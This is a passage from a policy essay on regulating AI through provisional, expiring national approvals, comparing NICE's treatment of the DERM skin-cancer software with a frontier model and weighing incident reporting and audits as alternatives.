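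A few companies, most of them American, make the strongest models, which supports the market-size view. Chatham House observes that most countries depend on some part of America's technology, much as foreign banks in 1988 depended on access to New York and London. A small country's early approval of a frontier model would scarcely matter, while an American refusal can make the model unavailable everywhere. Other countries have some ways around this: some prefer Chinese open-weight models, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its large market. Having few developers also makes supervision easier, as it did in civil aviation and nuclear power.

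### A provisional approval, tried on two products

An AI version of provisional approval could borrow from the EU's vehicle exemption and Japan's expiring approvals for cell therapies. A national authority would let a developer sell a product to a limited number of users in its country if the developer showed that the product was at least as safe as what people already used. The authority would send its file on the product to other regulators and publish the main results. Permission would lapse on a set date unless the developer had supplied the promised evidence, and the authority could end it sooner.

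Britain's treatment of DERM comes close to this. DERM already had a European certificate for high-risk devices, so the decision was about its use in the NHS, not market approval. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee first wanted more research but then decided to let hospitals use the system while evidence accumulated. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) requires the company to compare, within three years, clinics with and without the software, or the same clinics before and after introducing it. NICE checks progress every year, the company must report any significant change to the technology, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the evidence does not arrive. In its March 2026 review of the guidance, NICE updated the evidence plan but left the recommendations unchanged.

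DERM uses a fixed algorithm that does not update itself, so clinics can know which version they are testing. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway, so the main danger is a missed cancer. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one cancer in 20, the company would need it to catch all of about 59 confirmed cancers. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so roughly 1,000 referrals would be enough. If only one in 200 urgent referrals among people with black or brown skin were cancer (an invented figure), the company would need nearly 12,000 from that group. Three years may not be enough to collect them, and for now NICE also wants a health professional to check every case in that group.

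The pricing also encourages hospitals to share evidence. A hospital whose own staff review the software's findings pays £38.20 per referral, or £35.90 if it shares the biopsy results with the company. NICE will need to see those results too, because the company benefits if they look good.

The same terms fit Fable 5 less well.

| Term | DERM | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited territory** | Yes, NHS services only | Roughly, by blocking countries or accounts, but not by nationality |
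| **Limited scale** | Yes, though NICE set no maximum | Yes, while the company runs the model |
| **Evidence of equivalent safety** | Biopsies and dermatologists' judgements provide a comparison | No agreed comparison |
| **File shared with other regulators** | Yes, with protection for patients' data | Only if American security officials allow it |
| **Public results** | Yes | In summary, without the means of attack |
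| **Expiry date** | Three years, with possible extension | Yes, but months would suit better than years |
| **Revocation** | NICE can end its recommendation | Immediate, as in June |

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the limits on territory and scale, the expiry date and revocation would have become unenforceable. A provisional approval for a frontier model therefore has to forbid releasing the weights while it is in force. It should also expire soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months after giving a handful of organisations access. At that pace, a three-year approval would outlast the product.

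Equivalent safety is the hardest term to write. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses of safeguards partly by how much they add to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. That is a reasonable way to judge one product, but the test could loosen over time. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the danger could rise about 2.6-fold over ten models, even though each was nearly equivalent to the one before. Preventing this would require comparing every model with a fixed baseline, which a common standard could supply but a series of separate national approvals could not.

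### Whether approval suits AI at all

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a government licenses a product based partly or wholly on required experiments. They argue that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others, whereas a bad drug mostly harms those who take it. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation, but it lists measures, some of them urgent, that governments should pursue before approving frontier models.

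The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that, of the AI models held back in 2026, "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release". Published criteria would answer that complaint, but they would not settle what the product is or guarantee that the authority could test it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the timing problem in an American proposal for compulsory government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed the deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on whether the agency had enough staff.

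Incident reporting avoids the need to predict harm. The EU requires it, and in October the American task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models. Reporting depends heavily on how incidents are defined. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Raw totals can still mislead, since a careful company may report more incidents, as British device makers seem to have done. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore gives more weight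 to trends than to counts, provided reporting habits stay stable.

Audits avoid the problem of defining the product, because an auditor can examine how a company works without certifying each version of a model. But *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) objects that audits "produce reports, not licenses", and calls for authorities to issue machine-readable permits, each valid for a stated purpose and country. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks which standards auditors should use besides a company's own policies and existing rules, and warns against protecting companies from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports both independent evaluators and a government able to block or deter releases that carry a significant risk of catastrophe.

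Reporting and audits seem sufficient for harms that are fairly common and that people can recover from, such as a faulty credit decision. They are least useful when a developer publishes a very capable model's weights, because the first serious report could come after thousands of people had copies. Publication is also the easiest step to approve or refuse in advance, since it happens once, on a known date. But a national authority that approved it would be deciding for every other country, and none of them could undo the release.
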